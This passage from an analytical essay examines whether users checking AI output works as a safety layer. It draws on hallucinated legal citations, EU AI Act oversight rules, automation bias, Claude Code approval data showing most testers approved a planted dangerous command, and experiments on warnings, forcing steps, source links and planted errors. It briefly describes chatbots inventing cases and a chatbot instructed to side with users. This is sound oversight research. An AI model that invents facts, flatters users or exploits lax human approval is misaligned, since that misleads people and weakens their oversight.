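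Lawyers in small firms may also find checking more expensive. The lawyers in *Mata* said they turned to ChatGPT partly because their research subscription gave them limited access to federal cases. But small firms are common, so the Stanford figure doesn't show that their lawyers err more often than other lawyers who use AI.

Plausible output makes errors harder to find. Many of Hall's citations combined real and invented parts. One gave a real volume and page number, but the case printed there is a custody dispute with a different name. Another cited a real decision as being about trustees who profit from their position, when it was about the funding of Alabama's public schools. Looking up the case names would expose a wholly invented case in about a minute, but finding a false quotation or a misdescribed ruling requires reading the decision. Plausibility therefore explains why a quick check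 might fail, but not why Hall kept citing a case after his opponent had said it couldn't be found.

These cases are hard to explain as a sensible trade-off, at least with older tools. Suppose a lawyer needs an hour, which she values at $300, to check the citations in a brief. If the only harm she cares about is a $5,000 fine, checking is worthwhile when the chance of getting fined exceeds 6%. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article in which AI tools made for legal research gave hallucinated answers 17% to 33% of the time. At the 17% rate, checking is worthwhile for a lawyer who relied on a single answer if an error had more than about a one in three chance of leading to a fine. Most briefs would rely on more than one answer, and Rajan and Hall already knew that someone was reading their citations closely.

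A more reliable tool gives the lawyer less reason to check, as it did the office worker. If only one brief in 100 contained an invented case, an hour of checking would save her at most $50 in fines on average, although one invented case could still make her client lose an appeal. Courts don't accept this reasoning. Scott wrote that lawyers and people representing themselves must verify their work before filing it, "Full stop."

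Some lawyers may have believed they had checked their citations. Rajan argued that the judge's standing order did not clearly require "human verification only", which suggests he thought software could do the checking. The lawyers in *Mata* answered the court's doubts with text from the chatbot that had invented the cases. Asking the same system again takes little effort, but if it repeats its mistake, the user becomes more confident in a false answer.

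## Whether user checking can serve as a safety layer

Most chatbots carry a notice that their answers may be wrong and that users should check them. A company that relies on this notice is treating its users as a safety layer, meant to catch the errors that remain after the developer has trained the model to make fewer mistakes and perhaps added automatic filters. This works only if users check at all, choose to check the answers that are wrong, recognise the errors, and are free to act on what they find. The lawyers who filed invented cases mostly didn't check, but a conscientious user can still fail at the other steps.

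### How many errors checking can stop

Suppose that checking an output that contains an error reveals the error 70% of the time. A user will then catch about 70% of the errors in the outputs she checks and miss all the errors in the outputs she doesn't.

| What she checks | Share of all errors it contains | Errors caught | Outputs that stay wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A random fifth of outputs | 20% | 14% | 4.3% |
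| A random two fifths | 40% | 28% | 3.6% |
| A fifth chosen because errors are likely there | 80% | 56% | 2.2% |
| The fifth that looks most suspicious, when most errors look plausible | 10% | 7% | 4.65% |
| Everything | 100% | 70% | 1.5% |

Checking a well-chosen fifth of outputs catches as many errors as checking a random 80%. Checking a random fifth, even flawlessly, would catch only 20% of errors. Choosing what to check therefore matters more than resolving to be careful.

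But choosing this well is hard. Of 100 outputs, the user in the third row checks 20 that contain four errors and skips 80 that contain one, so the outputs she picks must be 16 times as likely to be wrong as the rest. A driver might manage this if she knows that her app often errs in one district. People who check only what looks suspicious, as some of those Kelley and colleagues surveyed do, could end up in the fourth row and do worse than by choosing at random.

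A second safety layer helps most if it catches errors that the first misses. If two reviewers each catch 70% of errors independently, only 9% get past both. If they miss the same errors, 30% get through, the same as with one reviewer. Software developers who supervise coding agents risk this kind of overlap. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, 2026) found that developers sometimes treat test results as a guarantee that an agent's code is correct. If the agent has already run the same tests, the developer is only repeating an earlier check.

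Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, had 36 people complete Python programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct, had a defect that made automatic checks fail, or had a silent defect that passed them. Participants readily spotted the faulty code when the checks failed, but often missed the silent defects while feeling highly confident. Some ran only generic checks, and others found evidence of the defect but misread it. User checking was therefore least effective on the defects that the automatic checks had missed.

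### What the law expects of overseers

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, which include many that employers, schools, lenders and police use. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. Paragraph 4(b) also requires that they be able to "remain aware of the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on its output, which the Act calls automation bias.

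These rules don't apply yet. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* lists start dates of 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products, such as medical devices. The first date was originally 2 August 2026, but National Law Review reports that the EU postponed it in an amendment that took effect in July 2026.

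Article 14 of the AI Act does not require overseers to catch any particular share of errors, and knowing about automation bias may not help them much. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a 2010 review, concluded that the bias affects experts as well as beginners, and that training or instructions cannot prevent it. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the law focuses on providers and doesn't adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. For example, an overseer whose employer gives her 200 cases a day may be unable to check them carefully, even if the provider has warned her about the bias.

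Article 14 is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. If each catches 70% of false matches, the second check could cut the share that gets through from 30% to 9%, but only if the two people don't tend to miss the same ones. EU or national law can waive the requirement as disproportionate for policing, migration, border control and asylum.

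*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) examined 41 policy documents from around the world. Twenty restricted decisions made "solely" by automated means, 14 emphasised that officials must keep their discretion, and seven called for "meaningful" human input. An agency can get round the first kind of rule by having someone rubber-stamp the algorithm's decisions. Green argues that the others fail too, because people are bad at judging which of an algorithm's recommendations to reject. For example, London police judged a facial recognition system's matches to be correct three times as often as they actually were. American judges often make the opposite mistake and overrule an algorithm's recommendation to release a defendant, so too many people are held in jail.

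Green's second objection is that these policies make flawed algorithms seem safe and shift the blame for their failures onto the staff who operate them. Detroit police arrested a man solely because of a facial recognition match that was clearly wrong. The companies behind the system blamed its users, and the police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work, although he had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green considers the chief and the companies more responsible than the detective, because they chose to deploy such an inaccurate system.

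Green's evidence is strongest for predictions, such as whether a defendant will be arrested again. A judge can't look up the answer, so she can only oversee the algorithm by making her own prediction, which may well be less accurate. But a lawyer can look up a citation to confirm that the case exists. Green also mentions an exception among predictive tools, in which child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of the errors made by an algorithm that helped them decide which families to investigate.

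### Watching for rare errors

An overseer has to keep paying attention even when the tool rarely fails. In the flight simulations described earlier, people did a poor job of monitoring a system whose reliability stayed constant, but only when they also had other tasks. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, tested 40 people in 30-minute sessions and found that this complacency appeared after about 20 minutes. People often use AI in these conditions because they want to get on with something else.

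People are also more likely to miss things that are rare. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes an experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues in which people missed 7% of the targets they were searching for when half of the displays contained one, but 30% when only 1% did.

Professionals also miss more when what they are looking for is rare. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal screening work over nine months, slowly enough that cancer remained rare. Six radiologists later reviewed the same 100 cases as a single set, half of which had cancer. Radiologists had missed a much larger share of the cancers during routine screening.

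*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 results from 29 publications on such searches. When targets were rare, people became much more inclined to say nothing was there, but no worse at telling a target from something else. The shift was about as large among professionals as among novices. Smaller studies tended to find larger shifts, so the average may be exaggerated.

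The shift is partly reasonable. If only one bag in 100 contains a knife, an ambiguous shape is probably not a knife. Similarly, someone whose chatbot has been right 200 times should want good evidence before deciding its next answer is wrong. But the shift also means *d*, the chance that a check catches an error, may fall as a tool improves. When targets became 50 times rarer in Wolfe's experiment, the number people missed per 100 displays fell only about twelvefold, from 3.5 to 0.3. A more reliable tool may still be much safer, but not by as much as its lower error rate suggests.

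Caruso and colleagues also found a larger shift when people learned after every search whether they had been right, probably because this kept reminding them how rare the targets were. In the experiments with persuasive AI advisers, feedback helped people resist an adviser that was always wrong. When a tool is nearly always right, the same feedback may make people more likely to miss its occasional errors. Chatbot users seldom get such prompt feedback, so rarity may affect them less than it affected people in many of these experiments.

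Supervising a partly automated car is a similar task, because the driver must be ready to take over from a system that usually works. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research group funded by US insurers, and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology studied 20 volunteers who drove such cars for a month. By the end of the month, drivers whose cars controlled both speed and steering within the lane were more than twice as likely to show signs of disengagement, such as using a phone, as they had been at the start. The study was small and measured attention, not missed hazards. But *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites other research in which drivers were less likely to notice road hazards when the hazards were rare.

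### Approving what AI agents do

An AI agent can do damage before its user sees a mistake, so Anthropic's Claude Code has traditionally asked permission before many actions. Users could choose to approve these actions automatically.

Anthropic studied how users' habits change with experience. New users automatically approved everything in about 20% of sessions, and those with 750 sessions behind them did so in more than 40%, according to Resilient Cyber's *The human in the loop illusion*. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often. The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which reprints Anthropic's findings, gives interruption rates of 5% of turns for new users and about 9% for experienced ones. (A turn is the work the agent does in response to one instruction.)

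Anthropic concludes that experienced users have switched from approving each action to letting the agent work and stepping in when necessary. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* describes the increase in interruptions as small. It may not reflect more supervision if experienced users' turns contain more actions. In a later Anthropic study, one instruction set off about five actions in a typical novice's session and 12 in an expert's. If the turns of new and experienced users differ by as much, new users interrupted about once per 100 actions and experienced users about 0.75 times. The records also don't show how many errors users failed to stop.

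Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a more direct test. Partway through a coding session, researchers replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the 1,053 paid testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had little to lose, and people may be more careful with their own files. Low stakes don't explain the drop during sessions as easily, because the stakes were the same throughout. However, people who click through requests without reading them may also have reached the 50th request sooner. Anthropic used the study to justify replacing most permission requests with an automatic check, so it had an interest in the result. Willison (2026), a software developer, wants more independent evidence about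 the automatic check's safety but agrees that asking people to click "OK" every few steps won't make them behave safely.

People approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests in ordinary use, but they reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval. Most of the commands are probably safe, so the high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. Some of the rejections must come from people preferring another approach rather than finding an error. Still, people seem more willing to think about a plan, which may affect everything the agent does next, than about another routine command.

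*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of these, 64% said they often approved at least one type of action without close review, as did 61% of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code. Reviewing the finished code can't replace reviewing the actions, because an agent that reads a password file or sends data elsewhere may leave no trace in the code.

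Developers who knew about the risks weren't more careful either. Of those who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved some actions without close review, compared with 43% of the others. The difference remained after Wu and colleagues controlled for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavy users might both hear of more incidents and approve more actions. The survey can't show that awareness makes people careless, and knowing about incidents isn't the same as knowing about automation bias. But it gives little support to the idea that overseers will check more closely if they are aware of a danger.

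### The case for relying on users

People sometimes choose sensibly what to check. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), based on 18 interviews and a survey of 115 software practitioners, found that their permission decisions depend on an action's risk and scope, whether it fits the task, and how well they know the agent. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 36% often let agents use the internet or connected tools without close review, but only 21% often let them read passwords and other sensitive files this way. However, developers working on safety-critical systems reported approving six of the seven types of action in the survey less carefully than others did.

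Knowledge of the subject probably makes people better at rescuing work that has gone wrong. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions. When a session ran into trouble, such as an error or a failed test, experts still reached verified success 15% of the time, compared with 4% for novices. Verified success required hard evidence, such as passing tests.

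This comparison is partly circular. An AI model rated users' expertise from the same sessions, using what they asked Claude to verify and whether they corrected it, so users who caught an error were more likely to count as experts. The problems were also visible, so the figures are little evidence about defects with no obvious signs. But the main finding is plausible, and it agrees with the experiments in which people judged an AI's arguments more accurately when they already knew something about the subject.

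A few careful users can also protect everyone else. If 10,000 drivers get the same wrong direction and each has a one in 1,000 chance of reporting it, at least one report is almost certain, and the company can then correct the map for everybody. This works less well for a chatbot that writes a new answer for each person, because a false quotation may appear only once, and then only the person who receives it can catch it. Reports can still alert the developer to a general weakness, such as a tendency to invent quotations.

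As the example of the three office workers showed, people can use an unreliable tool without being careless. But this defence is much weaker when the tool is an agent. A user who has turned on automatic approval has accepted the agent's actions in advance, so deciding to use the tool also means deciding to accept what it does.

### Harder errors and weaker incentives

As developers fix the obvious errors, users' checks become less effective. Suppose a user checks every answer from a tool that errs 5% of the time. Half of the errors are obvious, and she catches 95% of those. The other half are subtle, and she catches 45%. Overall she catches 70% of the errors, so 1.5% of the answers stay wrong. If the developer then eliminates every obvious error, the tool's error rate halves to 2.5%, but about 1.4% of the answers stay wrong, because she was already catching nearly all the errors the developer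 removed. If she also checks less, as the office worker would, and looks at only a random half of the answers, 1.9% stay wrong, more than before the tool improved.

Users also have too little reason to check when someone else bears the harm, as the man in Detroit and the Alabama lawyer's clients did.

If errors don't drive users away, companies also have less reason to fix them. Suppose a company has a million users who each bring in $100 a year, and its tool's errors cost each of them $20 a year. Fixing the errors would save users $20 million a year. But if only 1% of users would otherwise leave, the fix would let the company keep just $1 million a year in revenue, so it wouldn't spend $5 million a year on it. In the large search-engine experiment, the worse ranking drove hardly anyone away, though most users saw few bad results.

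Users' tolerance of errors weakens the pressure on companies to improve their tools but doesn't remove it. Business customers may test accuracy before they buy, and rival developers compete on published benchmarks. If Charlotin is right about the court filings, AI tools improved even though many lawyers had kept using the old ones.

Green proposes moving the burden of proof to the institution that wants to use an algorithm. A government agency would have to explain in writing why the algorithm suits the decision and give evidence that any planned human oversight works. It could not use the algorithm until the public had reviewed and approved this justification. A company that relies on its users to catch errors could be asked for the same kind of evidence. It could plant known errors in a trial, as Anthropic did, and count how many of them users catch. If users caught only 13.6%, as Anthropic's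 testers did, the company would have to plan for the other 86% getting through.

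## Interface features meant to make people check

When users miss most of a tool's errors, its developer can change the interface to make them check more often or more effectively. Most features aim to change a term in the earlier checking rule, or the user's belief about it. The terms are the tool's reliability (*r*), the chance that a check catches an error (*d*), the loss from a wrong answer (*L*) and the time and effort a check takes (*c*).

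| Feature | What it is meant to do |
| --- | --- |
| Standing warning | Lower the user's estimate of *r* |
| Forced thinking step | Make the user think whether or not it seems worthwhile, which may also raise *d* |
| Explanation or source link | Lower *c* |
| Marking of doubtful passages | Lower *c* and raise *d* by showing where to look |
| Display of past results | Correct the user's estimate of *r* |
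| Planted errors | Raise *d* by making errors seem less rare |

A feature can reduce overreliance without helping people tell right answers from wrong ones. If it only makes them warier, they will reject more wrong answers but also more right ones. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) summarises 18 studies of how people respond to AI errors and attempts to influence them. Nearly all measured whether people relied on the AI, but few directly measured whether they checked its answers.

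### Standing warnings

General warnings are the easiest feature to add, but Blanchard and colleagues found they had the weakest and most mixed effects. In *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail* (Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu, 2026), 186 medical students chose between two diagnoses for each of three patients. The researchers then showed them an argument for the other diagnosis and attributed it to ChatGPT. Some students also saw a prominent notice: "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info." Students changed 15.9% of their diagnoses with the notice and 15.3% without it.

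This is weaker evidence against warnings than the paper's title suggests. The students took so little of the advice that a warning could hardly have made them take much less, and the results are statistically compatible with a large effect in either direction. Each patient's symptoms also fitted both diagnoses, so a student who changed their mind wasn't necessarily making a mistake.

*Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) describes an experiment in which 198 people diagnosed an invented disease by judging whether tissue samples had more dark cells or more light ones. A simulated AI system made recommendations, which were always wrong for samples with 60% dark cells. Before starting, some participants read that AI systems "are not infallible". They misjudged about 17% of the samples with 60% dark cells, while the others misjudged about 30%.

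When Vicente and Matute repeated the experiment with 243 people, the benefit almost disappeared. People who had read the warning misjudged 32% of the samples and those who hadn't misjudged 35%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. People working without the AI misjudged only 4%. More than four fifths of those with the AI said they had noticed it making errors, and on average they put its error rate at about 20%, close to the true figure of 17%. They could have done the task almost perfectly by themselves and had a fairly accurate idea of *r*, yet they accepted about a third of the AI's errors. A warning that only lowers people's estimate of *r* can't do much to prevent this.

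The warning may have helped later, after the researchers switched the AI off. People who had read the warning misjudged 15% of the same type of sample, compared with 24% for those who hadn't and 6% for people who had never had the AI. But the difference between 15% and 24% was not statistically significant.

Warnings can also lower people's opinion of a chatbot without reducing its influence. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), 2,610 people discussed a real conflict in their lives with a chatbot instructed to take their side. Some saw a banner above the conversation warning that the chatbot might agree with them "even when you are wrong". They trusted the chatbot slightly less and found it less objective than people who saw no warning, but they were about as sure that they had been in the right and no more willing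 to make amends. The results don't rule out a very small benefit, and the study concerned flattery, which is harder to check than a factual claim.

Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024) report the most favourable result in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, which tested three features on 400 people. Participants answered two difficult logic questions from the US law school admission test, then saw advice from GPT-4o, which was wrong half the time, and could change their answers. One group's advice ended with a reminder to "verify this information", another group saw uncertain words highlighted, and a third got an argument that implied an answer without stating it.

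| Feature | Followed helpful advice | Kept their own answer against bad advice |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 66% | 44% |
| Reminder to verify | 71% | 56% |
| Highlighted words | 52% | 62% |
| Implied answer | 58% | 63% |

Only the reminder significantly improved the balance between the two. It may have worked better than other warnings because it came with every answer and included an instruction on what to do. But it did not significantly improve that balance in a second task, in which people estimated how many beans or sweets were in a jar. Bo and colleagues made many comparisons, so the one success could be due to chance.

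Companies may also hope that warnings will limit their liability, but Blanchard and colleagues doubt that warnings protect them much. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a tribunal held the airline responsible for misleading information from its chatbot, even though the correct information was elsewhere on its website.

### Steps that force people to think first

An interface can include steps that make people think before they accept an answer. Researchers call these cognitive forcing functions, an idea borrowed from medicine and aviation, where checklists serve a similar purpose. They don't rely on the user to decide when a check is worthwhile, but they also take up her time when it isn't. If the office worker's chatbot were right 98% of the time, a compulsory five-minute check would take about four minutes more per question than it saved.

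In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca and colleagues analysed the choices of 199 people who were asked to find and replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates in pictures of meals. A simulated AI system identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some people saw its suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others had to give their own answer, wait 30 seconds or click a button before seeing the suggestion. The results for these three steps did not differ significantly, so the table combines them.

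| Group | Right on all meals | Right when the AI was wrong | Followed the AI when it was wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No AI | 42% | 49% | – |
| Suggestion shown immediately | 56% | 8% | 64% |
| Forced step | 57% | 27% | 48% |

The forced steps undid just under half of the harm from the AI's wrong suggestions, but people's overall accuracy rose by only one percentage point. The AI was wrong on a quarter of the meals, so the 19-point improvement on those meals would by itself have raised overall accuracy by nearly five points. This implies that people did about five points worse on the meals where the AI was right (roughly 67% instead of 72%). Forced steps would therefore be most useful where accepting a wrong answer does more harm than rejecting a right one.

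People also rated the system as more complex when it had a forced step. Across the experiment, those who liked and trusted the AI more tended to do worse when it was wrong. A company that chose its design based on user preference could easily choose one that lets more errors through.

Raees and Papangelis list cognitive forcing among the few methods with a positive effect on appropriate reliance, but newer experiments are less encouraging. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026), 214 people reviewed an AI system's plans and drafts for five writing tasks, three of which contained a planted error. Before judging a draft, one group had to identify assumptions behind the plan, a second had to consider what would happen if a step changed, a third did both, and a fourth did neither.

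Ghosh and colleagues conclude that identifying assumptions reduced overreliance most. People who did this missed the fewest errors, and those who considered changes to the plan missed the most. The difference between these two groups was statistically significant, but the difference between identifying assumptions and having no forced step was not. In a further analysis that adjusted for differences between participants and tasks, people who identified assumptions gave less accurate feedback than those with no forced step. The experiment therefore doesn't show that identifying assumptions is better than having no forced step. Participants thought considering changes was the more helpful exercise, so their opinions were again a poor guide to what worked.

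*AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a larger failure, in which three forced steps did not reduce the influence of biased AI recommendations on 373 people's judgements of psychiatric patients' risk of violence. The steps helped least among people who don't enjoy thinking hard. *d* may have been low here, since a wrong prediction of violence is hard to spot however long one thinks about it. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* notes that making people wait before they answer has also failed to eliminate the extra misses that occur when the targets of a search are rare.

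Answering first may not help people notice that a tool has become less reliable either. *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* describes a test of 48 physicians in which an AI system became less reliable during the session. Half the physicians saw its recommendation immediately, and half gave their own answer first. Only three in each group reported the decline before the researchers asked about changes in the system. Those who answered first also became less confident in their initial answers, apparently because the AI had become less reliable, even though these answers were no less accurate than before.

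Another way to make people think is to leave the AI's answer implicit, as Bo and colleagues did. This helped people resist bad advice in both tasks, but they took significantly longer. In the estimation task, they had to finish the AI's calculation themselves to learn what it recommended. Only 67% moved their estimate towards helpful advice at all, compared with 91% of those who were shown the recommended number.

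### Explanations and source links

An explanation should make people check more if it makes checking easier than doing the task themselves. For example, checking that a marked route through a maze crosses no walls takes much less effort than finding the route. Vasconcelos and colleagues tested this in five studies with 731 people. Explanations reduced overreliance when the task was hard and the explanation was easy to follow. When the explanation was harder to understand, people used it less and accepted more wrong suggestions. People were also willing to give up some money for an AI system with clearer explanations, which suggests that they valued the effort saved.

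Unlike a line drawn through a maze, a chatbot's explanation usually doesn't make the answer easier to check. If a chatbot gives the wrong date for a battle and adds a paragraph defending it, the reader has more to read but is no closer to checking the date. Blanchard and colleagues describe an experiment in which explanations made people rate a chatbot's answers more highly, ask fewer follow-up questions and accept more wrong answers. The explanations seem to have raised people's estimate of *r* without lowering *c*.

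In another experiment that *AI Watchdog* cites, people were less likely to accept an AI system's wrong answers when they saw part of its solution than when they saw no explanation, and least likely when they saw the whole solution. The whole solution gives people more to check, which may matter more than making them work out the rest themselves.

Source links are more promising because they lead users to evidence outside the chatbot. Blanchard and colleagues found that source citations are associated with less reliance on wrong answers. But in one study they review, an intervention focused on sources made people more sceptical of AI in general and did not significantly reduce the influence of particular false claims.

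Links can also make an answer look reliable even if nobody opens them. *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) cites an experiment in which people were more confident in their answers when the AI system they consulted gave sources. This added confidence could cancel out the benefit of an easier check. Suppose the office worker's chatbot is right 90% of the time. Checking an answer takes her five minutes and saves her 4.2 minutes on average, so she doesn't bother. A link that cuts the check to two minutes makes it worthwhile. But if the links also make her think the chatbot is right 96% of the time, she will expect a check to save only 1.7 minutes and won't open them.

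Most people don't open the references in a chatbot's answer. *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026) compared how people used references across several chatbots. ChatGPT's users paid the most attention to them, but even they moved the cursor over references only about 22% of the time and clicked on them about 12% of the time. People were still satisfied with the answers, including those from systems with less accurate references.

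That is still far more than the roughly 1% of visits in which people clicked a source in Google's AI summaries. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* counted only clicks on the first three sources cited, so the true rate may be somewhat higher. People in a study may also look at references more than they would at home.

How an interface presents its sources may matter as much as whether it provides them. People more often preferred to hover over a reference than to open it, which suggests that they will check if it takes a second or two. *When Should I Trust This?* also cites research in which people engaged more with evidence when they could open it within the page, for example with a dropdown button. An interface that shows the relevant sentence from the source could reduce *c* much more than a link to a long article. But it would have to copy that sentence directly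 from the source, because a chatbot can misrepresent what it cites.

### Marking the doubtful parts

A user who knows which part of an answer is most likely to be wrong can check that part and skip the rest. The most common method of identifying such parts uses the probabilities that a language model assigns to possible next tokens, which are words or fragments of words, as it writes. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) scores each word by averaging the logarithms of its tokens' probabilities. If the three tokens in "uncertainty" had probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.8, the average would correspond to a probability of about 0.71, and the word would get an uncertainty score of 0.29. The interface colours words with higher scores a darker red, and users can set the minimum score for highlighting.

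This score measures how unsure the model was about its choice of words, not how likely the statement is to be false. The word "large" may get a high score just because the model could equally well have written "big", and a wrong date may get a low score because the model was confident about it. If the marks cover half of the errors, a user who checks only the marked passages will miss the other half.

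Bo and colleagues highlighted words in red if the model had given them a probability below about 37%, and in pink if the probability was between about 37% and 61%. As the earlier table shows, people who saw these marks resisted bad advice on the logic questions more often but seemed to follow helpful advice less. In the estimation task, 30% of them fully adopted helpful advice, compared with 47% of people who saw no marks. Highlighting also gave people a worse impression of the advice. They seem to have taken the red words as a reason to distrust the whole answer rather than as a guide to which parts to check.

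Bo and colleagues cite an experiment by Spatharioti and colleagues in which highlighting worked better, reducing overreliance among people using AI to search for information about cars. This may be because people can easily look up a doubtful fact about a car, but not a doubtful step in a logical argument. For computer code, Bo and colleagues suggest that highlighting the parts a programmer is most likely to change could be easier to interpret than highlighting those the model was least likely to write.

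Marking the well-supported parts has the opposite risk. Highlighted Chain of Thought (*HoT*, 2025) makes a model highlight the facts in a question that its answer relies on. When 63 students judged whether answers to arithmetic and reading problems were correct, the highlights helped them decide faster but also tended to make them believe the answer was right. Time saved is therefore a poor measure of whether people are checking better.

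### Showing people the tool's record

If people rely too much on a tool because they never learn which answers were wrong, an interface could show them. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, students resisted a bad adviser much more when they learned the right answer after each question. But a chatbot usually can't provide this feedback, because it would need the right answer and could then have given that to begin with. Feedback is more practical when events later show whether an answer was right, as when a program fails or a forecast comes due.

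None of the experiments discussed here tested a display that shows chatbot users which of their own past answers turned out to be wrong. The closest evidence concerns summaries of a tool's overall record. In another experiment by Vicente and Matute, 175 people did the tissue task. Those told beforehand that the AI was wrong 20% of the time misjudged 13% of the samples on which it gave bad advice. Those told that it was right 80% of the time misjudged 20% of these samples, and those given no figure misjudged 29%. Vicente and Matute conclude that only stating the error rate helped, although the two figures contain the same information.

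Other attempts to give people a reliability figure have had less effect. The simulated ambulance drivers drove much the same way whichever figure they had read. In the experiment by Anthis and colleagues, people bid less for the diagram tool when they had seen it make more errors, but the drop in their bids was less than a third of the drop in the tool's value.

People also can't tell from an overall figure which answers to check. They would need a record of where the tool tends to fail. Blanchard and colleagues describe a study by Cabrera and colleagues in which people who read short descriptions of an AI system's typical failures became better at detecting errors and relied on the system more appropriately in three kinds of task. A navigation app could similarly warn a driver that its maps are poor in one district, so that she can check the signs carefully there and check fewer elsewhere.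 Such descriptions would need frequent updates, because a new version of a tool may no longer have the old weakness.

### Planted errors

People miss more errors when errors are rare, so some organisations plant fake ones. Airport baggage screeners look at X-ray images of luggage for hours without seeing a bomb or a gun. Many countries require airports to use threat image projection, a system that inserts a picture of a weapon into the X-ray image of a real bag. A screener who spots the weapon learns immediately that it was a test. In the United States, screeners whose monthly results fall below a set standard must get more training.

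This may raise *d* in the checking rule by making threats seem more common. It also raises *L* for the screener, who now loses something by missing a picture of a gun, even if no real gun comes through all year.

*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* tested a similar method on 102 students, who searched for a T among L-like shapes. In the ordinary version, 25 of 250 screens contained a T. In another version, the researchers added 50 screens with feedback, either in a block halfway through or scattered among the others. When all 50 contained a T, the share of screens with a T rose from 10% to 25%. Students then found more of the Ts in the original 250 screens, and false alarms stayed below about 2%. They also took about 8% longer to decide that a screen had no T, not counting the time spent on the added screens.

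The benefit was mostly limited to targets like the planted ones. When students searched for both T and O, they improved more on whichever letter the researchers had planted more often. A further experiment suggested that planting targets worked mainly by making them seem more common, not by providing feedback. This is a serious limitation for AI tools because they can fail in many ways. A lawyer who gets used to spotting invented case names may be no better at noticing that the AI has misdescribed a real case.

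Planted errors must also look real. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, point out that some projected images contain visual flaws or show implausible situations. Screeners could learn to spot the flaws instead of the weapons, and their scores would then overstate how many real threats they catch.

*How Children Design and Reason about Trustworthy AI Chatbots* (2026) describes a system that plants errors in a chatbot's answers. Students wrote instructions for their own chatbots, and another AI model graded the instructions. If the instructions were unclear, the system rewrote the chatbot's reply to be fluent but wrong. Students couldn't turn this off and had no sign that it was on. The system stopped adding errors once they improved their instructions. This lets researchers study how students respond to plausible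 mistakes, but it could also teach students that clear instructions prevent errors, which isn't always true.

At work, planted errors could do harm if the user acted on one before the software corrected it. Suppose a chatbot gives 1,000 answers, 20 of them wrong, and a user who checks them all catches half of the errors. Planting 80 more might raise the share she catches to 70%, so she would miss six real errors instead of ten. But she would also spend time on the 80 planted errors, and the software would have to correct the 24 she missed before she used them. This could be worthwhile for medical diagnoses, but hardly for emails.

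### Whether the effects last

None of these experiments shows that a feature keeps working for weeks on people who value the tool highly. Participants typically spent about ten minutes on the experiment by Bo and colleagues, 15 on the meal task and an hour on the AI plans. Longer trials are possible. *Long-term Measurements* (2026) describes controlled studies of chatbot use that lasted weeks, including one on the effects of flattery, but none of them tested a feature meant to make people check.

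There are good reasons to expect these features' effects to fade. Bo and colleagues warn that people may learn to ignore a repeated disclaimer, as hospital staff and others do with alarms that are usually false. *Can't Stop* (2026), a study of ways to interrupt endless scrolling through short videos, raises the same concern about interruptions that never change. Within a single session, Claude Code's testers became much less likely to refuse a dangerous command after approving many requests. Airport screeners have worked with planted threats for years, but they can't switch the system off, and their employers monitor their scores.

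The participants may also have been easier to influence than the people who rely on AI most. In the experiment by Bo and colleagues, only 19% used chatbots daily and 30% used them rarely or never. Ghosh and colleagues found that people who were more familiar with generative AI were less likely to change their opinion of a draft after reviewing it. Some of them may have judged the draft well the first time, so this doesn't prove that heavy users would ignore a checking feature. But a trial on daily users could have a different result.

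People who value a tool for its speed have a strong reason to turn off anything that slows it down. Suppose a feature halves the number of errors people accept, but 40% of users disable it, and those users ask 70% of the questions. If errors are equally common in everyone's answers, the total number accepted would fall by only 15%. In a trial where people couldn't turn the feature off, researchers would measure a 50% fall.

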